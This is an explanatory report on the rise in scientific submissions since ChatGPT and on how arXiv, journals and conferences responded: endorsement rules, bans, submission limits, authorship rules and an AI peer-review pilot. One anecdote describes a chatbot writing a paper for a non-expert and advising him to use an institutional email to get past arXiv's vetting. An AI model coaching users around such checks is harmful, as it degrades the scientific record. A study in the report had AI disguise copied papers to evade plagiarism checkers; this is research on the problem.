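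The experiment used 18 preprints in immunology and cancer biology that journals were already considering. Referees wrote 50 quality reviews, about matters such as controls and statistics, and 114 impact reviews, about how far the findings advanced the field. Everyone who reviewed a paper's quality also scored its impact. Other referees read the quality reviews and then scored only impact.

Quality scores varied less from one referee to another than impact scores did. There were fewer quality scores, but the difference remained when the researchers repeatedly drew random samples of the impact scores of the same size. Papers that scored well on quality tended to score well on impact (correlation 0.73), but some sound papers scored poorly on impact.

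The result fits the NeurIPS evidence, but it is preliminary. The participants were volunteers, many of whom already knew about the project. The comparison of scores covered only 16 papers, after the researchers dropped one for technical reasons and another as an outlier, apparently because its scores showed a strong opposite pattern. The forms may also explain part of the difference, because the quality form had 13 rating questions and the impact form had five, and an average of more answers tends to vary less. Nobody checked whether the papers with high quality scores were correct.

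The separate scores did not save much work either. Referees who judged both quality and impact spent about 3.5 hours on a paper, and those who judged only impact spent 1.7. A paper with three referees of each kind therefore takes nearly 16 hours of expert time. Among researchers who had no previous connection to the project and were not contacted by anyone they knew, only 8.6% agreed to take part.

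### Does the prospect of review deter weak work?

Defenders of refereeing can reply that these experiments miss much of its value. An author who expects experts to read a paper may check the figures again, drop a doubtful claim or decide not to submit, and researchers who start with finished manuscripts cannot observe any of that. The reply is plausible, and vouching at the Royal Society gives it some support. That support is limited, because a fellow could refuse to communicate a weak paper, which is a stronger check than the prospect of a referee alone.

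Authors who submitted to NeurIPS in 2021 seem to have had little fear of referees. Their median estimate of a paper's chance of acceptance was about 70%, while the actual rate was about 26%, which suggests that many authors misjudge the risk of rejection. The survey could not include people who had decided against submitting, so fear of referees may still have deterred some of them.

The deterrent also depends on how accurate referees are and how much work a failed attempt takes. *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review* (Bergstrom and Gross, 2026) uses mathematical models to study how the incentives of authors, referees and readers affect one another. To take an invented example, if a weak paper has a 5% chance of acceptance at each journal, an author who tries ten journals has about a 40% chance of getting it published. Many authors will give up long before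 the tenth if each attempt takes weeks of work, but they have much less reason to stop if they can write and reformat a paper in an afternoon.

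## The rise in papers since ChatGPT, 2022–2026

On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that writes fluent text on request. It runs on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict which words come next. Researchers could now ask ChatGPT to draft an abstract, translate a paper or write the code for an analysis.

arXiv's submissions then rose sharply, though most of the rise came later than one might expect. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, gives 9,869 submissions for September 2016, 20,569 for September 2024 and 40,363 for September 2026. At the earlier pace submissions doubled in about seven and a half years, and at the later pace in just over two. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports another record in October, 42,152, although arXiv had just begun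 to limit each submitter to two papers a month.

The number of new papers on arXiv grew by only 14.3% between 2024 and 2025, to 284,486. The count for September 2026 was 70% above the monthly average for 2025, so the steepest growth came more than three years after ChatGPT's release. A likely reason is that AI systems could by then do much more of the research than the first chatbots could.

If arXiv had kept growing as it did between 2016 and 2024, it would have received about 24,700 papers in September 2026. It received about 15,600 more, and these made up 39% of the total. That figure is a rough estimate of the extra papers and a poorer estimate of how many AI caused, because the earlier trend already includes almost two years of ChatGPT and some authors may have come to arXiv for other reasons. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, also warn that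 papers becoming easier to produce does not by itself prove that AI caused a rise in submissions.

Boboris reports that repositories are receiving more papers per author each month. Unlike growth in the number of scientists, this adds papers without adding referees. arXiv received an average of more than 1,300 papers a day in September 2026, weekends included, compared with 1,200 on its busiest days in early 2022. The September papers led to almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, more than one for every five submissions.

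### Growth beside earlier rates

Journal publishers also report unusual growth. Submissions to Elsevier rose from 3.5 million in 2024 to more than 4.2 million in 2025, and submissions to Springer Nature rose by more than 30%, to 3.1 million (cited in Achim, 2026, *The Verification Bottleneck*). The doubling times below assume that each rate continues.

| What grew | Growth per year | Doubling time |
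|---|---|---|
| Published papers, much of the twentieth century | 4–6% | 12–18 years |
| Articles in two large databases, 2016–2022 | 6.6% | 10.8 years |
| arXiv submissions, September 2016 to September 2024 | 9.6% | 7.6 years |
| Elsevier submissions, 2024–2025 | 20% | 3.8 years |
| Springer Nature submissions, 2024–2025 | over 30% | under 2.7 years |
| arXiv submissions, September 2024 to September 2026 | 40% | 2.1 years |

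The first two rows count published papers and the rest count submissions. Submissions can grow faster because a paper that Elsevier rejects and Springer Nature then considers appears in both publishers' totals, and AI makes it quicker to reformat a rejected paper for another journal. Submissions are still the relevant number for editors and referees.

### Looking for AI in the text

Authors often don't disclose that they used AI, so researchers look for traces of it in the text. Language models overuse certain words, such as "delves". *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024) used this excess to estimate a minimum level of AI use. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) improved the method and applied it to 1.2 million open-access papers.

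Their calculation is easiest to follow for a single word. In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained the word "these". The trend from 2018 to 2022 predicted 33%. Without AI, then, 67% of abstracts would have lacked the word, and AI added it to at least 17 of those 67:

minimum share of AI-assisted texts = (observed share − expected share) ÷ (1 − expected share) = 0.17 ÷ 0.67 = 25%

Searching for a single word finds only some AI-assisted texts, so Holzwarth and colleagues looked for texts containing at least one word from a long list. By this measure, 19% of papers showed signs of AI-assisted writing in 2023, 52% in 2024 and 89% in December 2025.

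The 89% includes papers in which AI edited a single paragraph. In samples of equal length, Holzwarth and colleagues found signs of AI in 68% of those from discussion sections and 32% of those from methods sections. Most of the 89% would presumably have been written anyway, so the figure doesn't measure how many extra papers AI has produced.

The estimate also depends on how people would have written in 2025 without AI. It is too high if scientists have picked up the words that chatbots overuse from reading them, and too low if they delete those words to hide their use of AI. Other researchers use a model to rewrite human abstracts, then find the mixture of human and AI word frequencies that best matches real papers. Two groups did this for computer science abstracts from early 2024. One estimated 35% and the other 18%, because the result depends heavily on the model and the instructions given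 to it.

### Where one journal's extra papers came from

Editors at *Organization Science*, a management journal, could study papers before the journal had accepted or rejected any. *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6,957 first submissions and 10,389 referees' reports from January 2021 to February 2026. The journal received 42% more submissions between January 2024 and November 2025 than between January 2022 and November 2023. The paper describes the earlier period as pre-ChatGPT, but about half of it came after ChatGPT's release, so the comparison may understate the change.

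Pangram, a commercial program, scored how much of each abstract appeared to come from AI. The table covers submissions after ChatGPT's release.

| AI score of the abstract | Submissions | Rejected without refereeing | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Above 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

Submissions with little or no AI writing fell, while all the other groups grew by enough to offset that fall and produce the 42% rise. Gartenberg and colleagues conclude that AI explains nearly all of the rise. The scores alone cannot prove this. Suppose a journal used to receive 100 human-written papers and now receives 60, plus 82 with AI writing. Forty of the 82 may be papers that would have been written without AI, and the other 42 could have come from a growing field whose members all use AI.

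Their comparison of business schools is better evidence. In 2005 the University of Texas at Dallas began ranking schools by their papers in 24 journals, including *Organization Science*, and some schools responded by publishing much more in them. The researchers matched 48 of these schools with 48 that had published similar amounts before 2005 but had responded less. After ChatGPT's release, the schools that had responded more increased their submissions by about 1.2 a year more than the others did. The whole difference came from papers with more than a little AI writing.

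But more than half of that difference came from papers scoring between 15% and 30%, which editors treated at least as well as human-written ones. When the researchers left out schools in mainland China and Hong Kong, the increase in papers scoring above 70% was no longer statistically significant. Pressure to publish seems to have added papers, but many of them were not the heavily AI-written kind that editors usually reject.

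Gartenberg and colleagues think editors rejected those papers for their quality, without recognising AI writing. When the researchers compared papers by the same author, heavy AI use made no significant difference to the decision. Authors who rely heavily on AI may therefore have weaker papers to begin with.

In an independent test, the detector Pangram wrongly flagged fewer than one in a thousand human texts and missed between 0.5% and 4% of AI texts. But an abstract's score can be a poor guide to the rest of a paper, because when the researchers scored 230 full manuscripts, they found some with little AI writing in the abstract and a lot in the body. Pangram also cannot detect whether AI helped with the analysis. Gartenberg and her co-authors used AI to write code, outline sections and find phrasing for their own article, then revised it extensively, and Pangram scored the article at 8.8%.

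The journal coped by expanding from six deputy editors to eleven and from about 30 active senior editors to 60, which kept the average load steady or reduced it. Some deputy editors still handled more than 250 manuscripts a year.

### More papers per author

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much more individual authors wrote once they began using AI. The team, which included arXiv's founder, Paul Ginsparg, collected 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, a repository for social science and law. They treated the date of an author's first abstract with statistical signs of AI as the date that author began using it, and compared the author's output before and after with that of similar authors who showed no signs.

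AI users' output rose by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN. The researchers excluded papers on AI, so the boom in that field doesn't explain the difference. They do not claim that AI caused all of it. A scientist about to post five papers has more chances to produce an abstract with signs of AI than one about to post a single paper, so a burst of work can make someone look like a new AI user. The data also end more than two years before arXiv's record months.

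Authors writing in a second language seem to have gained the most. Among authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, output rose by 43.0% on arXiv and by about 89% on the other two servers. Among authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries, it rose by between 23.7% on arXiv and 46.2% on SSRN. Names are a crude guide to first language, but Holzwarth and colleagues found a similar pattern by country. In 2025, 37% of papers from mainly English-speaking countries showed signs of AI use, compared with 72% from elsewhere.

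Writing more papers did not necessarily help these authors get published. At *Organization Science*, teams based entirely outside English-speaking countries were much more likely to be rejected without refereeing, and using AI did not reduce the gap. AI may still have saved them weeks of work or the cost of a translator. After examining 21.36 million abstracts, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Large language models reshape the language of science* that AI may let more people take part in science while making papers harder for the public to read.

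### Polished prose as a sign of quality

Busy editors and moderators have long used good writing as a clue to good research, because producing it took time and knowledge of the field. Kusumegi and colleagues tested this with the Flesch score, which rates a text as harder to read when its sentences and words are longer. Among preprints without signs of AI, those with more complex writing were more likely to appear in a refereed journal or conference, but among AI-assisted preprints, they were less likely to. They found the same reversal in referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to a 2024 machine-learning conference.

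Gartenberg and colleagues used the same formula but treated hard-to-read text as badly written. By that standard, the average abstract at their journal became much worse after 2022. Long words can be either precise or pompous, so neither study's reading of the formula is quite right. But both found that AI writes complex prose, and that editors and referees think less of the research behind it.

Publication is an imperfect measure of that research, and the newest preprints had only months to get published before the data ended. If the result holds, arXiv moderators who look at a paper only briefly will learn less from its style than before. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will rely more on authors' names and universities. That would hurt unknown authors writing in a second language, who have gained the most from AI.

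### Copies from a health survey

Some of the new papers add almost nothing. The US government's National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) publishes data on Americans' health and diet that anyone can use. A typical formulaic paper uses these data to report whether one factor, such as a nutrient, tends to occur together with one condition, such as depression. Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles*, object that such papers ignore other causes and don't correct for the number of links someone could test. Twenty factors and 30 conditions make 600 pairs. Even if none had a real connection, about 30 would pass the usual 5% test of statistical significance, and each could become a paper.

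In *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025) found 411 NHANES papers that repeated one another, published in 112 journals between January 2021 and July 2025. The yearly number grew 17-fold between 2022 and 2024, though from a small base.

They also had AI write three redundant manuscripts designed to get past plagiarism checkers. The checker found overall similarity of 26%, 19% and 14%, but no single source matched enough of the text to reach the usual 5% warning level. This shows that AI can disguise a copy, but not that AI produced the 411 papers, since people were already selling formulaic papers before ChatGPT.

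NHANES is one of several targets. The GRADE Working Group's *AI-Assisted Paper Mills Are Flooding Health Research Databases* (2026) summarises a study in which Spick and colleagues used pre-2023 trends to project the number of papers from 36 health datasets. The actual numbers clearly exceeded the projections for nine of them, including NHANES and UK Biobank, a British collection of health and genetic data.

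### Referees who decline

Editors are finding it harder to recruit referees for all these papers. Achim cites figures from one large submission system, whose users accepted 43% of invitations to review in 2018 and 22% in 2024. An editor who needed three referees therefore had to invite about seven people in 2018 and about 14 in 2024.

Referees probably wrote about as many reports in 2024 as in 2018, while editors asked for many more. Invitations on the system more than doubled over eight years. If they exactly doubled between 2018 and 2024, referees accepted 44 invitations in 2024 for every 43 they accepted in 2018.

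AI cannot explain most of this decline. At six ecology and evolution journals, the share of invitations that led to a finished review had already fallen from 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015. The submission system's figures also end in 2024, before the steepest growth at arXiv and the large publishers.

### Fabricated, minor and valuable papers

The extra papers include fabricated work, sound but minor work, and good work that nobody would otherwise have written. No one has measured how many belong to each group. Ma (2026) argues in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* that the effort of writing a plausible paper used to filter out some unreliable work. That effort also kept some good work from appearing.

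Publishers are better placed than referees to stop fabricated papers. They can check who the authors are, ask for the data and compare submissions with one another.

A minor paper may pass all those checks. Referees could spend hours confirming that it is correct and help almost nobody, so an editor saves more time by rejecting it early or leaving it in a repository. Universities could reduce the number of such papers by no longer rewarding staff for how much they publish.

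Good new work needs more expert attention, whether it comes from a researcher who can now write fluently in English or from an AI system, like some of the 722 mathematics manuscripts OpenAI posted in October 2026. A limit on submissions holds back these papers along with weaker ones.

All the groups now contain AI writing, so editors can't use it to tell them apart. If *Organization Science* had rejected every paper with an AI score above 30%, its editors would have avoided 1,190 submissions after ChatGPT's release but lost 55 that they thought worth revising.

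## Submission limits, vouching and authorship rules, 2023–2026

arXiv changed its rules for authors four times between October 2025 and October 2026. Paul Ginsparg, its founder, explained to Singh (2025), who studies how AI is changing scientists' work, why moderators could no longer rely on a quick look at each paper. The abstract of an AI-written paper could seem reasonable, and so could single paragraphs. A moderator would often discover that steps were missing only by following the whole argument. Moderators who used to skim ten or fifteen abstracts a day have no time for that. The new rules put conditions on authors instead, which arXiv can mostly enforce without judging the science.

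### Surveys and position papers

On 31 October 2025 arXiv stopped taking review articles and position papers in computer science unless a journal or conference had accepted them after peer review. A review article surveys other people's research and a position paper argues for an opinion, so a chatbot can produce a plausible one without new data. Ginsparg had complained to Singh about surveys with no content, which authors wrote to pad their CVs, and about groups who cited one another to raise their citation counts. According to The Decoder, arXiv had never officially accepted either kind of paper, but moderators had let them in at their discretion. The change did not affect ordinary research papers. arXiv said it might extend the rule to other subjects.

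arXiv moderators now ask for proof of acceptance instead of reading the paper. Journal and conference referees still have to read it, so the rule mostly shifts the work to them. Good surveys also reach arXiv readers later, because they must be accepted first.

In November 2025 SocArXiv, a repository for the social sciences, adopted a blunter rule and began turning away papers about AI, even those written entirely by people. The pause was meant to relieve the moderators and give a committee time to draft a policy, and it lasted about three months, according to SocArXiv's director, Philip Cohen (2026). Moderators could often apply the rule after reading a title, but it also shut out careful work on AI. SocArXiv made case-by-case exceptions for some empirical studies of AI in society.

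### Endorsement by a person

Ginsparg told Singh that he became seriously alarmed on a hike with his son, who asked a chatbot how to publicise a new theory of the universe. In under five minutes it wrote an abstract and a complete paper with figures and references, and explained how to submit it to arXiv. When his son asked whether his lack of expertise would be a problem, the chatbot recommended registering with an institutional email address.

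An institutional email address used to be enough, in most cases, for a new arXiv author to be endorsed automatically, although former students and hospital staff often have one too. On 21 January 2026, arXiv stopped accepting the address alone. According to Jones (2026), first-time authors now need an endorsement from an established arXiv author in the same field, while people who have already posted in that field do not need an endorsement. In mathematics, according to *Math Endorsement*, people are endorsed automatically only if they have an institutional address and have claimed authorship of an earlier paper that a co-author submitted. Ralph Wijers, the astronomer who chairs arXiv's editorial council, told Jones that the rule was mostly meant to discourage very junior, unskilled people from "sending some rubbish to arXiv".

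The change brings arXiv a little closer to the Royal Society's system of communicators, though arXiv still asks less of the person who vouches. Some endorsers do more than arXiv requires. The computer scientist Martin Monperrus asks for the full draft, skims it, and runs it through an AI review for basic soundness before endorsing anyone. He presents this as a way to save time, because strangers ask him to vouch for more papers than he can study.

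The rule is hardest on people who know nobody in the field. One independent researcher told arXiv about a disability and asked for an accommodation. The researcher reports that support staff said they could not make exceptions.

Submissions kept growing despite the endorsement change. arXiv received more than 30,000 papers in a month for the first time in March 2026, two months after the change, and more than 40,000 in September. In 2025 Ginsparg had attributed the surge mainly to new submitters. If he was right, either many newcomers found endorsers in 2026 or people who already had permission began submitting much more. arXiv's later explanation for its monthly limit fits the second possibility better.

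### A year's ban for unchecked text

In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chaired arXiv's computer science section, announced a penalty for authors who had plainly not checked what a language model wrote for them. Under the terms quoted by 404 Media, they are banned for one year, after which arXiv will take their papers only once a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted them. Dietterich asked for "incontrovertible evidence", such as references to papers that do not exist, a chatbot's leftover offer to make changes, or a note telling the author to fill in a table with the real numbers from the experiment. According to Jay Peters of The Verge, a moderator documents the evidence, the section chair confirms it, and the author can appeal.

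Moderators can identify a fake reference by looking it up, without judging the paper's argument. Dietterich reasoned that if authors did not check the model's output, readers "can't trust anything in the paper". The rule also doesn't penalize anyone who uses AI and checks the result. It catches carelessness, but a dishonest author can evade it by deleting the chatbot's remarks and verifying the references.

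Steinn Sigurdsson, arXiv's scientific director, later described a somewhat milder penalty to CERN Courier (2026). He said that after the suspension arXiv requires prior peer review "in a number of cases", and usually lifts the requirement after three peer-reviewed papers. Every co-author who agreed to be on the paper shares the blame. When a member of a collaboration of thousands posts a paper without permission, arXiv expects the collaboration to find and punish that person, whom arXiv may also suspend.

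Enforcement is the weak point of arXiv's ban. Zhenyue Zhao and colleagues, including Ginsparg, found nearly 150,000 invented references in papers posted on four repositories in 2025. Reese Richardson, who has traced fraud among journal editors, raised the problem of scale in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Thousands of arXiv papers a year would qualify for the ban, and staff would have to decide each case and answer the appeals. If 5,000 papers qualified and each took an hour, the work would occupy nearly three people full time. If arXiv pursued only a few cases, authors would have little to fear. Anna Abalkina, who studies paper mills in Berlin, still welcomed the ban because research has few ways of enforcing its many rules.

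### Two papers a month

arXiv's limit on submissions took effect on 1 October 2026, the day it was announced. It works as follows:

- Each person may submit two new papers per calendar month, counted across all subjects.
- Nobody may have more than three active submissions at once, a rule that dates from 2024.
- A rejected paper uses up one of the two places. A paper that the author withdraws before arXiv announces it does not.
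- Only the person who submits the paper is charged for it, so co-authors keep both of their places.
- New versions of a posted paper do not count. After the fifth version, authors may replace a paper once a week.

The older limit matters mainly when arXiv is slow to decide on submissions. An author with two September papers still pending could submit only one in October.

Boboris, announcing the limit for arXiv, recalls that one person could once write only so many papers, and that moderators dealt individually with the few who submitted far more. AI has removed that practical constraint. She describes the limit as a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Dietterich, by then chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council, defended it as fair. In a statement quoted by Gault (2026), he said that a relatively small share of authors were submitting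 many poor papers, which could leave other people's work waiting for days or weeks. arXiv also complained of "salami papers", in which authors split one study into several publications.

Some scientists and writers would welcome slower publishing for its own sake. Cutts (2026) begins her argument in *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually* with a pen-pal app on which letters take time to arrive.

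### The objections to arXiv's limit

Prachee Avasthi, a biologist who campaigns for open science, published her objections the day after the announcement. Avasthi (2026) argues that arXiv has made the amount of science on record depend on how much time its volunteers can spare. A researcher with AI tools and automated equipment may produce a new result every few days. If arXiv limits that person to the old pace of writing, the public record falls further behind the research each month, and the fastest workers reach the limit first. She would rather arXiv used AI to do more of the checking.

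She also thinks arXiv's limit is aimed at the wrong people. If a small group causes the trouble, arXiv could restrict that group. The limit covers every category, although submissions to the AI category grew more than sixfold in two years while submissions to the others roughly doubled. A paper mill can get around the limit by rotating the people who submit. The limit could still hold up a laboratory that finishes three papers at once after two years' work, or a student who wants to post several thesis chapters. Because rejected papers count toward it, cautious authors may also hold back unusual work.

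Her objections about volunteers and about paper mills conflict. If a mill can have a different person submit each paper, so can a laboratory, and five colleagues could together post ten papers a month. The astronomer who blogs as telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to do this. The limit therefore mainly restricts people who write alone. Some of them are generating papers in bulk, but others are independent researchers or students who have nobody to share submissions with. Rotating submitters is also harder for a mill than it was in 2025, because each new submitter may need an endorsement.

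arXiv had already tried restricting individuals, and a moderator had to examine each case before doing so. A uniform limit takes no such judgement. But it treats an author's third good paper exactly like a third bad one, and Avasthi is right that arXiv has given no test for when the stopgap should end.

arXiv asks for work that is "complete, polished, and ready to be shared", but Avasthi wants researchers to also post single figures, failed experiments and small changes of method there. Another laboratory might use these years before a full paper appeared. Her proposal would help researchers share more, but moderators or machines would have to check many more items.

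### The first month under the limit

The October record of 42,152 papers that Times Higher Education reported was 4.4% above September's total, but October has an extra day:

- September: 40,363 ÷ 30 = 1,345 papers a day
- October: 42,152 ÷ 31 = 1,360 papers a day

Measured this way, submissions rose by 1.1%, compared with average growth of about 2.8% a month over the previous two years. The difference could be a small effect of the limit or ordinary variation, since arXiv has set monthly records in October before.

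Even a successful limit might barely change the total. If 500 people had each been sending six papers a month, holding them to two would remove 2,000 papers, or 5% of September's submissions, and growth at the recent pace would replace them in less than two months. Those papers might still have taken up a great deal of moderators' time. A better test of Dietterich's argument would be whether other authors now wait less.

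### STOC's public submissions

The programme committee of the ACM Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of the main conferences in theoretical computer science, adopted experimental rules for 2027. An author may appear on at most five submissions. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and referees may use AI.

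The committee wrote in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write a paper on an important problem without understanding the paper. The committee wants authors to use the video to show that they understand their paper, or can at least talk about it. An author could read out a chatbot's explanation, but this would be risky because colleagues can watch the video and ask questions later.

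Most conferences keep rejected submissions private. STOC's published list lets other researchers see who sent a weak one, much as readers of *Philosophical Transactions* could see who had communicated a poor paper, so authors have more to lose by submitting weak work. Publishing the list also removes any protection that hidden names offer unknown authors, and it might discourage young researchers from submitting risky ideas.

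In November 2026 the public list contained 1,665 STOC submissions, compared with about 800 at earlier editions. If each paper received three reports, a number assumed for illustration, referees would write almost 5,000 reports instead of about 2,400. The rules did not keep submissions at their old level. They may still have deterred some authors, but nobody knows how many papers STOC would have received without them. The count also doesn't show how many of the additional papers are good.

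STOC's limit is harder to evade than arXiv's because it applies to every author on a paper. Colleagues can't get around it by taking turns submitting. They would have to leave somebody's name off a paper, and few people will give up credit for a result they care about. But the limit is per person, so the field as a whole can still submit many papers. If every paper had three authors, 1,000 people could submit 1,666 papers without anyone exceeding five.

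### Fees, reviewing duties and hiring

AI conferences had been under strain for longer and had tried charging authors fees or requiring work from them. The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence introduced a $100 fee for each submission in 2026. It waived the fee for a paper if none of its authors had another submission, and promised to spend the income on supporting referees. A group that submits five papers with an author in common therefore pays $500. A rich company can easily afford this, but a student whose supervisor is a co-author on several submissions has to pay the $100 even if the student has submitted only one paper.

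Reviewing duties raise the supply of referees along with the number of papers. Suppose each paper needs three reports and must bring one author who will write three. The load formula then gives

reports per referee = (submissions × 3) ÷ (submissions × 1) = 3

however many papers arrive. In practice one person may be the only qualified author on six papers, and somebody who reviews under compulsion may do it badly. CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, therefore made authors' own papers depend on their conduct as referees. In 2025 its chairs rejected 19 papers that would otherwise have got in, because an author had abandoned their reviews or written extremely poor ones. The penalty punished co-authors who had done nothing wrong, and 19 papers are very few among the roughly 13,000 that CVPR received.

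Fees and duties make papers harder to submit, but authors will keep submitting them if publications win them jobs. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reports in *How Will We Judge?* (November 2026) that a group of theoretical computer scientists has proposed changing this reward. They urged hiring committees to consider at most three works that a candidate has produced since July 2026, alongside any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands those works.

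Under this proposal, a fourth recent paper would add nothing to an application. The proposal reverses a habit that developed around the Royal Society's *Catalogue of Scientific Papers*, when candidates for the Society began to submit lists of publications. Candidates would still have some reason to write 20 papers, since they could pick the best three. The interview is meant to discourage this, because a person who produced 20 papers with AI may struggle to explain any of them in depth. Committees would need time to read three papers and question the author properly. A department also has little reason to adopt the proposal first if its candidates will later seek grants from agencies that count papers.

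### Journals' rules on AI authors

Within two months of ChatGPT's release, a few papers listed it as a co-author. Journals soon ruled this out. In May 2023 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, stated that chatbots cannot be authors because they cannot be responsible for a work's accuracy, integrity and originality. arXiv also bars chatbots as authors. Everyone who signs a paper there takes full responsibility for its contents, however they produced the text, and must report any significant use of AI.

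In practice, a responsible author answers questions, corrects mistakes, withdraws the paper if it is wrong, and can be punished for misconduct. arXiv's one-year ban works because people want to post again. Joseph Banks refused anonymous papers at the Royal Society for a similar reason.

Authors have mostly ignored the duty to disclose their use of AI. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge in AI-assisted academic writing*, found that 70% of 5,114 journals had a policy on AI, usually one that required disclosure. AI-assisted writing grew about as fast in those journals as in the others. He and Bu also searched the full text of 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found 76 that disclosed the use of AI. If only a fifth of the 75,000 involved AI, about one in 200 of the teams that used it said so. The search may have missed some statements, and many authors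 probably thought that correcting their English did not need one, but neither explanation comes close to accounting for so few disclosures.

Editors can seldom prove that an author concealed the use of AI, and an honest author may fear that disclosing it will make referees think less of the paper. Some writers disclose it anyway. Avasthi begins her attack on arXiv by saying that she "ranted to Claude", had it organise her ideas into a post, and then argued with it and revised the draft. Mathematicians also seem to have become much more open about using AI. By late November 2026, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026).

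### Who signs an AI-written proof

A disclosure statement is enough when a person did most of the work and AI helped. It is less satisfactory when AI wrote the paper, because the people who sign it may have contributed little beyond the question. Quanta describes three approaches to crediting such work. Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for humans. OpenAI signs its papers as a company, and Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author.

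They disagree partly because authorship both records who found a result and identifies who will answer for it. A single name is enough when one person does both. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page solution to the invariant subspace problem, a famous question in the theory of infinite-dimensional spaces, with Claude as its author. An internal model had found the argument, and Anthropic's researchers had confirmed it. The author line accurately records where the argument came from, but it does not identify the people at Anthropic who would have had to withdraw the paper if it had contained a mistake.

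OpenAI's practice makes responsibility clearer. Retraction Watch reported that in October 2026 the company withdrew three mathematics manuscripts over a sign error, the day after posting them. A company can issue a correction quickly and has a reputation to protect. But a corporate signature also hides who checked the work, much as the secret ballot hid how members of the Royal Society's Committee of Papers voted.

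The Leiden Declaration reserves credit for people who can be questioned about a paper. But if a model found a proof after a single prompt, this rule could lead someone to claim a discovery they did not make. Journals could avoid this by naming a human guarantor and stating separately how the result was found. The guarantor would answer for the paper without claiming to have discovered the result.

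### The Fields medallists' statement

On 11 September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, raised a different objection in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark, because solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

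Rewarding mathematicians for solving famous problems also rewarded understanding, because they usually had to develop ideas that others could apply elsewhere. Solving a problem is a weaker proxy for understanding when a company wants a solution for an announcement, because the company has less reason to develop or explain the ideas. STOC's committee had the same worry about individual authors, and its video requirement is one attempt to make somebody explain the ideas.

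The companies carried on after the statement, and twenty-five days later OpenAI posted its 722 manuscripts. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the company's model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each.

There is a case for what the companies are doing. Mathematicians can build on a statement once it has a correct proof, even an ugly one, and a counterexample can save people from spending years trying to prove something false. Readers can also come to understand a proof after it appears, as they often have with difficult human proofs. These are reasons to think an unexplained solution has some value, which the medallists did not deny. They were concerned with what the companies' contest rewards, because a mathematician who spends months explaining an AI's proof may get less credit than the company got for posting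 it.

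## Machine reviewers, proof checkers and venues for AI-written papers, 2025–2026

arXiv and STOC responded to the growth in papers by limiting what authors could submit. Other organisers tried to get more checking done, by asking AI systems to review papers or computers to verify proofs. A few researchers also set up separate conferences and journals for AI-written work.

### The AAAI-26 pilot

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) runs one of the largest AI conferences. It received more than 30,000 submissions for its 2026 meeting, about twice as many as the year before, and recruited over 28,000 people to judge them. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers added one AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that went to full review, all of which also had at least two human referees. The organisers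 labelled the AI reviews clearly and did not let the system give a score or recommend a decision.

Language models tend to write poor reviews when someone simply asks for one, so the organisers divided the job into steps:

1. Software converted the paper from PDF to plain text, and the model received both versions.
2. The model examined the paper separately for its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to test calculations and search the web for earlier research.
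3. It combined its findings into a draft, looked for unsupported claims and conflicts with the paper, and wrote a final version.
4. Another automated check looked for faults such as revealing the authors' names, and a person inspected its critical judgements.

The system reviewed all the papers in less than a day for under a dollar each, or less than $23,000 in total. OpenAI, a sponsor, donated the credits. Referees in the *PLOS Biology* experiment spent 3.5 hours on a full review, and at that rate people would have needed about 80,000 hours to write as many reports. But the AI reviews did not replace any human reviews, so the pilot saved the referees no work.

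### What the participants said

Authors, referees and senior committee members returned 5,834 questionnaires, each about a single review. They rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). On average, they preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria. The table shows the AI reviews' largest advantages and all three of their disadvantages.

| Criterion | AI reviews compared with human ones |
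|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | better by 0.67 |
| Raising points nobody had considered | better by 0.61 |
| Suggesting improvements to presentation | better by 0.54 |
| Suggesting improvements to research design | better by 0.49 |
| Thoroughness | better by 0.48 |
| Overemphasising minor issues | worse by 0.38 |
| Making technical errors | worse by 0.22 |
| Giving wrong or unhelpful suggestions | worse by 0.11 |

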